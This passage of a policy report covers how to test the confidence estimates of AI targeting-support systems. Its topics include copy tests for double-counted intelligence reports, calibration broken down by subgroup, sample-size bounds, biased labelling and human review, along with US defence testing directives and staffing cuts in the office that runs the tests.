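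- A copy should not raise the probability by more than it varies when the system reads the same file twice.
- An independent report should raise it by more than that.
- A credible contradiction should lower it by more than that.

The tester should track the probability of one fixed claim, not the system's confidence in whichever answer it picks. If contradictory evidence lowers the probability of "military" from 60% to 20%, the system has responded strongly, but its confidence in its chosen answer has risen from 60% to 80% because that answer is now "not military."

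The same approach works for other inputs. Reversing the order of two reports should change nothing if their dates stay the same. Making a record older should lower confidence by an amount that reflects how often such buildings change use.

These tests need to be repeated whenever the inputs change. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes military decision-support systems that combine sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, social media and chat messages, and that can add new data streams during operations. A new stream may repeat the same informant's story as an old one, and a test run before the stream was added can't show whether the system would detect the repetition.

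### Why an average calibration score can hide the failure

Suppose a system raises its confidence when reports agree and lowers it when they conflict. It assesses 1,000 buildings. For half of them it has three copies of one report, and for the other half it has five independent reports, four of which classify the building as "military" and one as "ordinary". Every report is 80% reliable, and the system gives 89% as its confidence each time.

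| Reports | Buildings | Stated confidence | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, all "military" | 500 | 89% | 80% |
| Five independent, four to one for "military" | 500 | 89% | 98.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 89% | 89% |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident by 9 percentage points when the reports agree and underconfident by 9 when they conflict. If the threshold for acting were 85%, it would recommend action on all 1,000 buildings. About 108 of those recommendations would be wrong, including 100 for buildings whose reports agree.

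Testers should report calibration separately by how much the sources conflict, how much they depend on one another, and how old the data are. They should measure age from when someone last checked the fact itself, not from when someone last renewed the entry, a difference that apparently mattered in Minab.

The cases above the threshold for action need separate results too, because they can be a small share of the total. Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers have a stated confidence of 98.5% but are right only 80% of the time. That gap adds less than 0.6 percentage points to the average calibration error, yet these may be the only answers that lead to a strike.

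Some proposed designs would make errors in this group especially harmful. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose software that uses the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk to decide which targeting steps a person must verify. Detections with high confidence could skip an analyst's inspection, although a person would still authorise each attack. This saves time where the AI is reliable, but detections with high confidence caused by double counting would also skip inspection.

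### How many cases are enough?

If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking which error rate p would give a perfect result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases, p is about 1%.

Test cases can be dependent just as reports can. Suppose the 300 cases come in groups of ten, each group drawn from one set of satellite images, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. By the effective-number formula, they are worth

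300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent cases

The bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%, which is too high to establish that the system meets a 95% threshold. Getting back to 1% would take about 1,650 cases in such groups. This is an approximation, but ignoring the groups would overstate the certainty of the test's results.

A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. Testers can allow for this by planning a larger test, since one error in about 475 cases, or two in about 630, also gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate.

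Testing subgroups separately requires many more cases. Three levels each of conflict, dependence and age make 27 groups, which at 300 cases each require 8,100 independent cases. If each group has its own bound, one or two of the 27 bounds could also be too low by chance. Simulation can supply 8,100 cases, but real investigations usually can't, so an organisation should use its real cases to test the groups that lead to action.

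Detecting a large calibration failure takes far fewer test files than certifying a low error rate. Suppose a system states 98.5% confidence on each of 30 files whose reports all agree. If it is right only 80% of the time, it will make three or more mistakes in 96% of such tests, compared with 1% for a calibrated system. A small test using copied reports would therefore be worth running even where certifying a low error rate is impractical.

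### What if nobody knows the right answer?

Testers can seldom establish reliably whether a military target was correctly identified. After a strike, the building may be rubble, and the only people who know what it was used for may be people the attacker can't interview. If an officer rejects a target, there is little reason to investigate it further.

Checking only the targets that reviewers approve misstates the system's accuracy. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and is right about 900. Reviewers reject 50 of the wrong targets and 90 of the right ones. Of the 860 they approve, 94% are right, so a study of approved targets would overstate the system's 90% accuracy because reviewers had already removed some of its errors. The study would also miss the 90 valid targets they rejected.

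A better method is to choose a random sample of files before anyone makes a decision and investigate every file in the sample. If that is too expensive, the organisation can check a smaller share of the rejected files and give each more weight, so that if it checks one in ten, each counts as ten. Lowrance and colleagues also recommend that analysts inspect some sensor data without any cue from the AI, because that is the only way to find the targets it missed.

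The label must come from evidence that the system didn't use. If one informant produced the three reports and the label, a system that accepts the informant's reports will appear to be right every time, even if the informant is wrong about 20% of buildings. Labels also have to be more accurate than the confidence being tested. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a system that is right 98.5% of the time will appear to be right only 89% of the time.

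Real buildings in friendly territory could provide better labels. A tester can confirm which are schools and which are depots, then give the system only the kinds of images and reports it would have abroad. However, these buildings may look different from those abroad, and nobody there is trying to hide anything. Old intelligence cases with settled answers are more realistic, but the answers may be in a language model's training data.

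The copy test can be run without knowing whether the building is a military site, because adding a copy should leave the probability unchanged either way. An organisation can therefore run it on current files, using a separate version of the system so that the planted copies never reach an operational database.

### Testing the reviewer and the system together

A person usually makes the final decision, so tests should measure the error rate after human review. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 5% of the correct ones. If reviewers have their own evidence and reject 50 of the wrong recommendations, 5.5% of those they approve are wrong. If they see only the same copied reports as the system and reject 10 of the wrong ones, the error rate is 9.5%.

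Showing people a system's confidence doesn't reliably improve the decisions they make with it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve the decisions that person and model made together. The paper suggests that improvement also depends on whether the person knows something the model doesn't.

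Li, Yang and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024) that miscalibrated confidence scores made users' decisions worse and that users had trouble noticing the miscalibration. Users noticed it more easily when they were told how well calibrated the AI was, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve. Neither of the two experiments involved military reviewers, whose training and time pressure could strengthen or weaken these effects.

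An organisation can test how a confidence score affects human review by randomly assigning files to reviewers with the score hidden, shown alone, or shown with the number of independent sources. Some files should contain copied reports, and reviewers should work at the pace they use in practice. In Israel, officers described checks of about 20 seconds, so a trial that allows ten minutes per file would be a poor guide to that kind of review. The organisation should count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers stopped and the right ones they rejected.

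The number of reviewers matters as well as the number of files. If ten people judge 30 files each and errors by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 decisions provide only about as much information as 44 independent ones.

Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

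### What do official rules require?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt, and further testing after software changes. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its data inputs and surroundings.

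However, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as finding and prioritising targets, so the directive applies to software built into a weapon. It does not seem to cover software that only recommends targets to a person, as Maven does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition.

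The directive doesn't mention calibration. It repeatedly requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work properly, but this means assurance from testing, not the probability a system assigns to a target. A weapon could presumably meet the directive's requirements without anyone checking whether its probabilities are calibrated.

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems in general. It requires testers to use independent data that the developers haven't seen, including examples unlike the training data, and to evaluate the people and the AI together. These requirements are sound for any fusion system. The manual's examples of performance measures include accuracy, precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real targets found). All three can be good while the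 system's stated probabilities are wrong, because they depend only on its final answers.

The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover language models that summarise intelligence. The Department of Defense's separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and standard methods for testing national security AI within 120. The memorandum defines reliability and robustness but doesn't mention calibration. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what safeguards would apply if the updated directive shortened testing. The Pentagon had apparently not published the update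 by early December, and some of the test methods may stay classified.

#### Who would run the tests?

The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing has lost most of its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 (cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The 2025 reorganisation plan also cut the office's budget by almost 80%.

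The summary of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO found that this constrains oversight of both the largest programmes and those designed to field weapons quickly. The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees in 2025, and GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit requirements for programmes outside the largest category. Testing by conflict, dependence and age takes more cases and more statistical expertise than measuring accuracy, so a small office could easily leave it out.

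#### Checking language models against Directive 203

Directive 203 sets rules for intelligence reports, including the probability ranges for terms such as "likely". Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit, asks how to verify that a language model follows these rules. It focuses on objectivity, political independence and whether readers can trace claims to their sources. It gives no test results and doesn't address whether the model's probability terms are calibrated.

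Directive 203's scale makes a copy test easy to design, though the directive doesn't prescribe one either. A tester could give a model three independent reports about the building and ask for an assessment, then replace two of them with copies of the third and ask again. If the model first answered "almost certain", it should now choose a weaker term. A model could fail this test and still cite every source correctly.
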